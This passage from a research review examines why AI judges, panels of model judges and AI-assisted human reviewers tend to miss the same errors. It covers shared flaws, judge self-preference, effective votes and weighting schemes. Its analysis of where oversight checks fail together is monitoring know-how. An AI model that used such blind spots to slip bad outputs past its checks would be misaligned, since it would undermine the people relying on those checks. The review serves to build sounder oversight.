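| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Using more than one model nearly doubled the benefit of voting, but changing the prompt had almost no effect. Even the mixed-model groups gained less than half of what they would have if their failures had been independent. Failures were also more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, which is consistent with difficulty being part of the cause.

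### Shared difficulty and shared flaws

Separately built checks may fail on the same cases because of *shared difficulty*, where the case would defeat many checks however they were built. They may also fail together because of a *shared flaw*, where the builders relied on the same wrong belief, tool or reference data, and a check built without it would get the case right. Two versions built by method A have a phi of 0.33 in every row of the covariance table, so we can't tell from their record whether method B would do any better.

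In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment and found what looks like a shared flaw. They gave the original specification to AI coding agents built on 23 models, which wrote programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 48 versions that passed the entry test, two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. In 81 of the 146 pairs where the versions were in different languages and both failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs.

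Most of these failures came from one geometric shortcut. Two of the conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the points lie almost in a line. The agents were able to handle these inputs, since 27 of the 48 versions never failed, including all 11 written with OpenAI's Codex. Checking a flawed program against a Codex version would have exposed these errors, but checking it against another program that used the same shortcut would not.

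Separately built checks can miss the same errors when they share a flaw. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue in which two verification paths imported the same table of constants, so they always interpreted status codes the same way. A second pass found the errors by checking against the source's own description of its data, including its published definitions of the codes.

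Inspecting the faults helps to separate the two explanations but does not always settle the matter, because programs can share a fault and rarely fail together, or fail together because of different faults. In the 1986 experiment, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. This shared mistake made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. Knight and Leveson also found that many of the faults behind coincident failures seemed unrelated and were in different parts of the programs.

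A more direct test is to run a check built by another method on the cases the existing checks got wrong. If the new check handles them well, the old ones probably shared a flaw. If it also fails, the cases may be difficult, or both methods may share a flaw. Littlewood and colleagues point out that difficulty always depends on how people develop the programs, so no case is hard in itself. For AI judges, it is still unclear how much of the correlation comes from difficulty. Yang's estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how he measured it.

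The remedy depends on whether the checks share a flaw in their method or the same cases are hard for every method. In the worked example, if method A has a flaw that method B lacks, replacing one of two A versions with a B version could cut the joint failure rate from 2.54% to 0.46% or less. If the same cases are hard for both methods, the replacement doesn't lower the rate. Reducing the difficulty of the hard cases from 0.5 to 0.25 would cut the rate to 0.66% without any change of method.

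At the water company, a brief fall in chlorine between two hourly log entries is hard to detect for anyone who reads the logs, and more frequent entries would help both the judge and the engineer. If they both miss a bad report because they use the same wrong safety limit, better logs won't help, and they need a reviewer who looks up the limit in the regulations.

Ordinary testing may not fix either problem. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests tend to catch mistakes found in only one program and miss those that several programs share, perhaps because testers share the programmers' misconceptions. If testing removed every failure on the easy cases in the example, each version's failure rate would fall from 6.8% to 5%, but the joint failure rate would stay at about 2.5%, so phi would rise from 0.33 to 0.47.

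## Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, and often pick the same wrong answer when there are several to choose from. The broadest evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which used results from two public leaderboards, run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face and by Stanford (HELM), and added a new hiring task. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

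For each pair of models on a leaderboard, Kim and colleagues counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 4 |
| Same wrong answer, average over pairs | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if models chose at random among the wrong options | 12.7% | 33% |
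| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

In the hiring task, 20 models rated how well 60 resumes fitted 30 job descriptions, covering all 1,800 pairings. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of these pairs by hand and took each model's error to be the difference between its rating and theirs. The errors of two average-quality models from different companies correlated at about 0.65, although such ratings are partly a matter of opinion. The researchers then simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable.

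Random choice is a low baseline for the leaderboards, because one wrong option often looks more plausible than the rest. Suppose a question has nine wrong options, and any model that gets it wrong has a 60% chance of choosing one of them and a 5% chance of choosing each of the others. When two such models are both wrong, they choose the same option 38% of the time (0.6² + 8 × 0.05²), even if they have nothing in common except the question. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for this or for differences in difficulty. Both models are still wrong when they choose the same tempting option, so this objection affects the explanation for shared errors more than the harm they do.

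Some apparent shared errors are caused by mistakes in the test. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and in six of those, either the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases are rare, however, and every pair of models shared more wrong answers than random choice would produce.

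### Provider, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues used a regression to find which pairs of models were most alike. The table shows how much each feature added to the rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer, with the other features held fixed.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
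| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

On HELM, which includes the large commercial models, accuracy mattered far more than shared company to how often two models gave the same wrong answer. The regression explained 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

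Goel and colleagues also found that errors grow more alike as models become more capable. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy. To avoid distortion from companies building one model from another, they compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. CAPA, which adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, rose with accuracy on both tests.

A more capable judge may therefore make fewer mistakes while sharing more of them with the model it checks. Which effect matters more depends on the size of each. In the hiring simulation, firms did best when they all used the latest models, because the models' greater accuracy outweighed the greater correlation between them.

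### Models from 2026

Current models also tend to make errors on the same questions, even when they come from different families. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of older tests, the mean correlation (phi) between models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families. On MMLU-Pro, it was 0.40 within a family and 0.38 between families. In a larger pool of 67 models, which also included GPT-5.5, every model failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% that Chen predicted from the pairwise correlations. Some of these shared failures may be due to mistakes in the answer key, which would cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

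Multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures, because when many models answer a question, at least one is likely to guess correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from a set of graduate-level science questions, all the models tested failed on the same 12.7% of the questions.

Choosing a judge from another model family helps less than one might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how often pairs of models accept the same false claim, using 15 models with downloadable weights from five families. In their main comparison, a simple classifier read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but both models accepted almost the same share of false claims (8.9% compared with 9.8%). With a second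 type of classifier, different-family pairs again had less correlated errors (0.35 compared with 0.42), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was slightly higher (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

Correlation accounted for only about half of the joint miss rate here, and the models' own error rates accounted for the rest. The joint rate varied from 0.5% to 29% between pairs, so a company that chose its judge by family alone could easily end up with a pair at the high end. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, a 2026 study of rough numerical estimates by 15 small models, gives even less reason to rely on family. Errors correlated at 0.59 between models, and were not distinguishably more alike in pairs from the same family than in other pairs.

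*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

### Why a judge overrates models that share its errors

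Companies often use a model judge because they have no answer key. Kim and colleagues studied the simplest version, in which the judge answers each question itself and marks another model correct if the two answers match. There are four ways in which this can turn out:

- If both are right, the judge correctly gives the model a mark.
- If only the judge is right, it correctly withholds the mark.
- If only the model is right, the judge wrongly withholds the mark.
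- If both are wrong, the judge wrongly gives a mark when the answers match, and correctly withholds it when they differ.

The judge's estimate of the model's accuracy is therefore wrong by

judged accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions with the same wrong answer − share on which only the model is right

The table below applies this to a judge that is right on 800 of 1,000 questions.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Weaker model, less like the judge | Weaker model, more like the judge | Stronger model |
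|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 550 | 580 | 770 |
| Only the judge right | 250 | 220 | 30 |
| Only the model right | 50 | 20 | 130 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 90 | 144 | 42 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 60 | 36 | 28 |
| True accuracy | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 64% | 72.4% | 81.2% |

A weaker model gets few questions right that the judge gets wrong, so it gains more marks from errors it shares with the judge than it loses unfairly. A stronger model loses more than it gains. The two weaker models are equally accurate, but the judge rates one more than eight points higher because it shares more of the judge's mistakes. The judge misses 36% of that model's 400 errors and 22.5% of the other's.

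Kim and colleagues found this pattern with real models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. They recommend calibrating a judge separately for each model it assesses, using questions with known answers.

Goel and colleagues ran a more realistic test, in which nine judges read written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions and decided, without an answer key, whether each was right. The judges were open models from 2024, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They gave higher scores to models whose errors were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because accurate models deserve high scores and also resemble the judges more. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation for each judge was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

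In one case, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, marked 71% of answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, scored against an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. Leaderboards often exclude the judge from their rankings to prevent favouritism, but this doesn't stop the judge from favouring models similar to itself.

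Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The larger model's accuracy rose on average from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller model's 79.2%. It gained most on tasks where the two models' errors were least alike, plausibly because the smaller model can correct only mistakes that it doesn't make itself. The correlation between error similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. This doesn't establish causation, and Goel and colleagues point out that a causal test would require making a model less similar without making it worse.

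### Open-ended answers

Models also respond similarly to questions with no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) gave 100 open-ended prompts to models from 2024 and early 2025. They converted the answers to lists of numbers that represent meaning and compared them on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

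Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures overstate the effect. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, but two answers to the same prompt will look similar simply because they share a topic and format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time still used a river. Neither team collected human answers, so it is unclear whether people's answers would be more varied.

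This work gives researchers a convenient way to study why different models' outputs resemble each other. It provides little evidence about how often models miss the same bad case, because using the same metaphor is not an error.

### What causes the shared errors

Question difficulty is the simplest explanation for shared mistakes, and probably accounts for part of the overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, which suggests that the tests contained tempting wrong options. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so few questions were too hard for every model, even allowing for lucky guesses. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity between models on harder questions, too little to explain why similarity rises with capability.

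If difficulty alone explained shared mistakes, all equally accurate pairs of models would also share about equally many. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared pairs drawn from 38 models. Because some wrong options are more tempting than others, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would match. They then measured how similarly the two models in each pair write by compressing their answers to unrelated prompts, since texts with a common structure compress better together than separately. Pairs that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, after controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22, but it suggests that shared mistakes depend partly on the models themselves.

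*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found less sign that models share gaps in knowledge. If they did, questions that depend on the same missing piece of knowledge should tend to be right or wrong together. Across 24 models, Ali found hardly any such grouping beyond what overall skill explains. The largest pattern was one small model's preference for certain answer letters.

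Different language models may make the same mistakes because developers train them on much of the same web text. This overlap could explain why, as *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports, four models all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 questions about writing systems. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports that generative models mislabelled many of the same documents, and suggests similar data and training procedures as the reason. Neither study pretrained otherwise identical models on separate bodies of text and compared their errors, which would be the most direct test of whether shared text causes shared mistakes.

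The closest available test concerns metaphors. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) took a version of Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained and trained it to follow instructions, using 950 general examples and 30 metaphors on other topics. For four of the five topics they tested, the model then favoured a particular image that was not in the new examples. Adding a single example with the favoured image made the model use it in 48% to 92% of its answers. By contrast, the model needed five to seven copies of an example comparing time to a sandwich to learn that image. Fortier and colleagues conclude that this later training mostly reveals and strengthens tendencies from pretraining. They studied only one model, and it is still unknown whether factual errors spread between models in the same way.

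*Training on other models' outputs* has had a more direct test. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models judged the resulting students against one another. Li and colleagues measured how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' rates for that student. The excess was between 16% and 28% in comparisons involving Gemini but close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias is not universal. It grew with the proportion of the judge's answers in the training data, which is good evidence of a causal effect.

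This experiment shows that judges favour answers in a familiar style, which is not quite the same as missing the same factual errors. It is still a warning for the water company, whose writing model may have learned from its judge's answers even though the two come from different vendors. Vendors seldom disclose such training.

*Similar preference data*, the human or machine ratings that developers use to make answers more appealing, is the least tested explanation. Goel and colleagues found that errors converged more strongly among models trained to follow instructions, but that training includes more than preference ratings. Fortier and colleagues compared successive stages of training in two model families and found that answers were already very similar after the first stage, before any preference training, and became only slightly more similar afterwards. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026)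 compared models before and after all these later stages and found that the finished models' outputs were 8 to 14 times more similar in their word pairs.

Later training can also make models less alike. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared Llama 3.1-70B with Hermes 3.1, which starts from the same pretrained weights. Their preferences correlated at only 0.05, while Llama's correlated at about 0.6 with those of three unrelated models. But Hermes gave a usable answer only 37% of the time, so its result is very noisy.

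### Errors that a model repeats every time

A simple way to look for errors is to ask one model the same question several times, on the assumption that its answers will vary if it doesn't know the right one. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied cases where this fails. They called an error *self-consistent* if the model gave an answer with the same meaning in 15 further random samples. Among Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models from 2024, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

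Repeated sampling does little to detect errors that a model makes consistently. Tan and colleagues tested a method that measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies between samples. They scored it by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. The method scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Bradley found extreme examples when he asked GPT-4o nine reading questions 1,200 times each, without the passages they referred to. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

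Using a different model does help with these errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is much lower than the 42% and 60% on the leaderboards, partly because those figures leave out every question that either model got right, and because Tan and colleagues required Llama to repeat the error in every sample.

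They then had a second model read the first model's answers, and trained a classifier on both models' internal activations to spot the errors. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the score rose from 0.825 to 0.879 with Llama 3.1-70B as the second model and to 0.869 with Qwen2.5-72B. A small second model from either family raised it only to about 0.84, so the second model's size mattered more than its family.

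## How much does a panel of model judges add to one judge?

A panel of model judges usually does better than its average member, but often no better than its best one. The most detailed evidence comes from Kohli, whose nine judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from seven families but amounted to about two effective votes. Another panel with equally correlated errors beat all its members, so the number of effective votes alone doesn't determine how much a company gains by adding judges.

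### Nine judges on four tests

Kohli used three sets of language questions for which earlier researchers had collected 100 human answers per item. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each set, split equally among low, medium and high human disagreement, and marked a judge wrong if its answer differed from the most common human answer. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two AI answers, and each item has a fixed reference answer.

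Kohli then simulated independent judges for comparison. For each real judge, Kohli recorded how often it gave each answer when the reference was "implies", "contradicts" or "neither", separately for the three levels of human disagreement. The simulated judges voted at random at these rates, 10,000 times per item. They matched the real judges' accuracy and typical mistakes, but did not tend to fail on the same items as each other, except where human disagreement predicted it.

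| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the panel beat the average judge (67.5%) by 4.5 points but the best judge by only 0.2. The prediction for independent judges is as high as 94% partly because their wrong votes would split between two wrong answers. If there were only one wrong answer, nine independent judges who are each right 67.5% of the time would together be right about 87% of the time.

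Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the answers and sampling more randomly left the panel at 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes on MNLI. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, effective votes fell to 1.94 and accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors. Alternatively, explicit reasoning may push all the models to read the sentences more strictly than the annotators did.

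Judges from the same model family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different families. The two same-family pairs had a phi of about 0.44, and the other 34 pairs averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the panel gave just 1.93 effective votes.

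A much larger panel did no better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports that 32 judges gave between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes on the same three language tests.

### Is the reference answer right?

Many of the MNLI items are ambiguous. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000, and the most common answer to the rest may be wrong. Using doubtful answers as the reference can inflate the correlation between the judges' errors. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were among the third on which annotators disagreed most. On average, 35% of annotators had chosen the panel's answer.

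Ambiguity explains only some of these shared errors. On 22 of those 51 items, fewer than half the annotators had chosen the reference answer. Every judge also got the other 29 wrong, and if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. On the 179 clear items, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, only slightly more than on the full set. RewardBench, which doesn't rely on a human majority, gave the lowest figure of the four tests, although a shared bias towards the answer labelled A may have contributed.

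Li and colleagues compare the panel's votes with the full spread of human answers, so they don't have to choose one right answer. Suppose 60% of people choose the first answer, 30% the second and 10% the third, while the panel splits 90%, 10% and 0%. The panel's squared error is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.14. The expected squared error is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.54, for one randomly chosen person's answer, and 0.54/*m* for the average of *m* people's answers. On this item, the panel has the same error as 0.54/0.14, or about 3.9, people. Li and colleagues averaged the errors over all items before dividing, and found that their 32 judges were equivalent to 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Adding any number of similar judges would raise these figures to at most 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

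Kohli also estimates that human panels have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The simulated human panels used ten labels drawn independently from the 100 for each item, so unlike a model, no voter kept the same habits from one item to the next. The most popular human answer was also treated as correct, so a misleading item could make all nine models wrong together but could not make the human majority wrong. Careless answers raise the human figure too, since ten people answering at random would count as ten effective votes.

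Kohli's treatment of difficulty has a similar weakness, because it measures difficulty by human disagreement, which may be a poor guide to what models find hard. Disagreement among the judges correlated with human disagreement at only 0.30. On MNLI, shared difficulty measured this way appears to explain only 6.8% of the gap between the real panel and independent judges. Sorting items into ten levels of human disagreement instead of three raised that share to 13.5%, and a measure based on other models' errors might explain much more. The evidence that the judges fail together is therefore stronger than the evidence about why they do.

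Reference answers from a model create the opposite risk, because a judge that repeats the model's mistake is marked right. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) had 13 openly available models score answers from three collections. The judges' scores correlated at 0.71 on the collection with reference labels from GPT-4, and at 0.49 on the two with human labels. The researchers link the higher figure to GPT-4's labels, but they calculated it from the judges' raw scores, without using the labels. Judges' scores also correlate when the judges are right, especially if a collection mixes very good answers with very bad ones. When the researchers correlated whether each judge came close to the reference, the result was between 0.45 and 0.53 on both the GPT-4 collection and one of the human-labelled ones. This gives no sign that the judges shared more errors where GPT-4 supplied the labels.

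### Better than which judge?

The case for panels of model judges draws heavily on *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which compared GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge, with a panel of three smaller models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). The judges decided whether another model's answer matched a reference answer. The table shows how much they agreed with human reviewers beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

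| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets of questions, at less than a seventh of the cost. It did slightly better than its best member on two sets and worse on the third. GPT-4 trailed the panel partly because of its instructions, since telling it not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

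Kohli reconciles the two studies by describing Verga and colleagues' baseline as the average judge. The baseline was actually GPT-4, a single large model outside the panel, but the two studies are still compatible, because a panel can beat a particular outside judge, or its own average member, without beating its best member.

Correlated errors make it harder for a majority vote to beat the best judge. Suppose the water company's best judge misses 10% of bad reports and two others each miss 20%. If their errors are independent, a majority vote misses 7.2%, so adding the weaker judges helps. If the two weaker judges both miss the same 12% of bad reports (a phi of 0.5), the majority vote misses at least 12%, because two votes are enough to accept a report. If any one judge could reject a report, the panel would never miss more bad reports than the best judge does alone.

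*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports a panel that beat all its members. Each judge read a product description and decided whether it supported, contradicted or left open a stated attribute, such as a silver finish. The panel used seven models with three prompts each, making 21 configurations. The mean phi was 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. On 12,726 products the panel was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best configuration and 88.0% for the average one.

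However, the reference labels favour the panel. When the panel agreed with the label assigned by the program that generated the data, as it did for 88.9% of products, the researchers accepted that label without review. Any judge that disagreed with the panel on those products was therefore marked wrong, even if the panel was mistaken. An expert checked 400 of these labels and overturned 12, which implies that about 2.1% of all products have a wrong label that the panel agreed with.

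Counting those as errors lowers the panel's accuracy to about 93.1%. The best configuration's accuracy would be between 90.0% and 94.2%, depending on how many of the mislabelled items it got right. It would need to get about three-quarters of them right to match the panel, so the panel's lead is probably real but smaller than the published three points.

The panels in these two studies have similar numbers of effective votes, but voting helps much more on the product data than on MNLI. On the published figures, the average judge's error rate on the product data is 12.0%, and voting lowers the panel's to 4.8%. On MNLI, the average judge's error rate is 32.5% and the panel's is 28.0%. The favourable labels account for some of this difference. The task may account for more, because a product description often makes the answer clear, so other judges can outvote one that misreads it.

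### What is a unanimous verdict worth?

Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. A unanimous verdict is therefore more likely to be right than a split one, but it is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges would be.

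Unanimous verdicts were more reliable on the product data, where Scarinci and colleagues' expert checked 100 of them and found no mistakes. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

The share of unanimous approvals that are wrong depends on how common bad cases are. Suppose the water company's judges unanimously approve 10% of bad reports and 90% of good ones. If half of all reports are bad, 10% of the unanimous approvals are wrong. If one report in twenty is bad, only about 0.6% are wrong, although the judges are no better at catching bad reports. The error rate among unanimous approvals can therefore be low even when the joint miss rate is high.

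Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, measured how often model judges unanimously accept false claims. They made 300 false claims by changing a number in true statements and another 300 by changing a name. Three small models from different families judged the claims without looking anything up. All three accepted the same false number 3.13 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, and the same false name 18.13 times as often. The average correlation between judges (phi) was similar for numbers and names, at 0.40 and 0.37, so the multiple for names is probably higher because each judge on its own accepted fewer of the false names.

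In the best case, where Zhou and Lin gave the same three judges a reliable and relevant reference text for each claim, the judges never unanimously accepted a false one. With references from an ordinary text search, the panel still accepted fewer false claims than it did without references, but it also rejected more true ones.

Sending reviewers only the cases on which the judges disagree is a common way to save their time, but these results show that it misses errors on which the judges agree. On Kohli's MNLI items, reviewers would receive 681 of the 1,000 items, including 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but not the other 29 errors.

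A judge's confidence doesn't protect against shared errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 73 of the 84 cases where a different type of judge model was confidently wrong.

### Weighting correlated votes

If some judges are better than others, or repeat one another's errors, it seems sensible to give them unequal votes. Kohli tried three established methods:

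- *Dawid–Skene* estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without using the reference answers.
- *Accuracy weighting* gives more weight to judges that did better on items with known answers.
- *Correlation weighting* also uses known answers, but gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap with others'.

The table shows how many percentage points each method gained or lost compared with a simple majority vote.

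| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy weighting | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correlation weighting | +0.4 | +0.7 | −2.5 | +1.4 |
| Best single judge | −0.2 | +6.5 | +2.5 | +2.8 |

Dawid–Skene can overrate judges that share an error because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. Accuracy weighting hardly changed the results. On MNLI, at least, this was because the judges were all right between 64% and 72% of the time, which made their weights nearly equal. Correlation weighting did best on three tests but badly on AlphaNLI, perhaps because it relied on correlations that did not hold for new items.

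Kohli's conclusion that no weighting can make up for correlated votes is too strong. It rests on the first two methods, which closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. But giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting, and on SNLI it closes nearly half the gap. Finding the best judge requires known answers, as Kohli notes, but so do two of the three methods. A company that has such answers should compare any panel with its best judge before paying for more judges.

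When judges give scores instead of votes, Acharya and colleagues recommend replacing the average with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance from all the judges' scores. This limits the effect of one judge that returns nonsense. When the researchers replaced 30% of the scores with random extreme values, the typical error of a three-judge panel was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. When no scores were replaced, the geometric median's errors were up to 6.4% larger than the average's. The geometric median tolerates bad scores only from a minority of judges, so it offers no protection when most of them make the same mistake.

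### Which extra judges help?

Asking the same model again adds almost nothing. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had a small Qwen3 model choose the better of two answers. It was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The correlation between repeated votes was above 0.94 for the Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax, a second model family.

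Yang and colleagues predicted the accuracy of these repeated votes with a formula that allows for correlation. Each item has its own probability *q* that a vote is right. If votes are right with average probability *p* and have correlation ρ, then *q* follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with parameters

*a* = *p*(1/ρ − 1) and *b* = (1 − *p*)(1/ρ − 1)

When ρ is high, *q* is close to 0 or 1 for most items, so further votes repeat the first. If three votes are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time when they are independent, 82.5% when ρ is 0.4 and 80.1% when ρ is 0.9. The formula's median errors on two tests were 0.8 and 0.4 percentage points, compared with 7.8 and 9.3 for predictions that assumed independence.

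Varying the prompt improves a panel somewhat, but varying the model improves it more. In Scarinci and colleagues' study, one model with three prompts was right 89.9% of the time on average, and three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time. The mean phi was 0.53 between prompts for the same model and 0.34 between models. This gap is larger than the one Kohli found between same-family and cross-family pairs, probably because Kohli's same-family pairs were different models, not one model with different prompts.

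The best judge to add to a panel may be one that is mediocre on its own. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and tried replacing one or two members. On each of four tests, they found a replacement that raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the errors more varied. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and those they added ranked between 15th and 32nd. The most accurate judges had largely given the same verdicts as one another. The gains may be partly luck, because Li and colleagues searched thousands of panels and scored them on the same items. A company that selects its judges this way should test the final panel on cases not used in the selection.

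## Is a human reviewer who sees an AI's answer still a separate check?

A person who sees an AI's answer before deciding is only partly a separate check. Suppose the water company's model judge gives the wrong verdict on 10% of reports, and its engineer, working alone, gives the wrong verdict on 20%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2% of reports. The company then shows her the judge's verdict before she decides, and she adopts it on half of all reports, as often when it is wrong as when it is right. When the judge is wrong, she is now wrong in all of the cases where she adopts its verdict and in 20% of the rest, which makes 60% overall. Both are therefore wrong on 6% of reports, three times as many as before.

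Her own accuracy improves at the same time, because the judge makes fewer mistakes than she does.

| Share of the judge's verdicts she adopts | Her error rate | Share of the judge's errors she repeats | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 50% | 15% | 60% | 6% |
| 90% | 11% | 92% | 9.2% |
| All | 10% | 100% | 10% |

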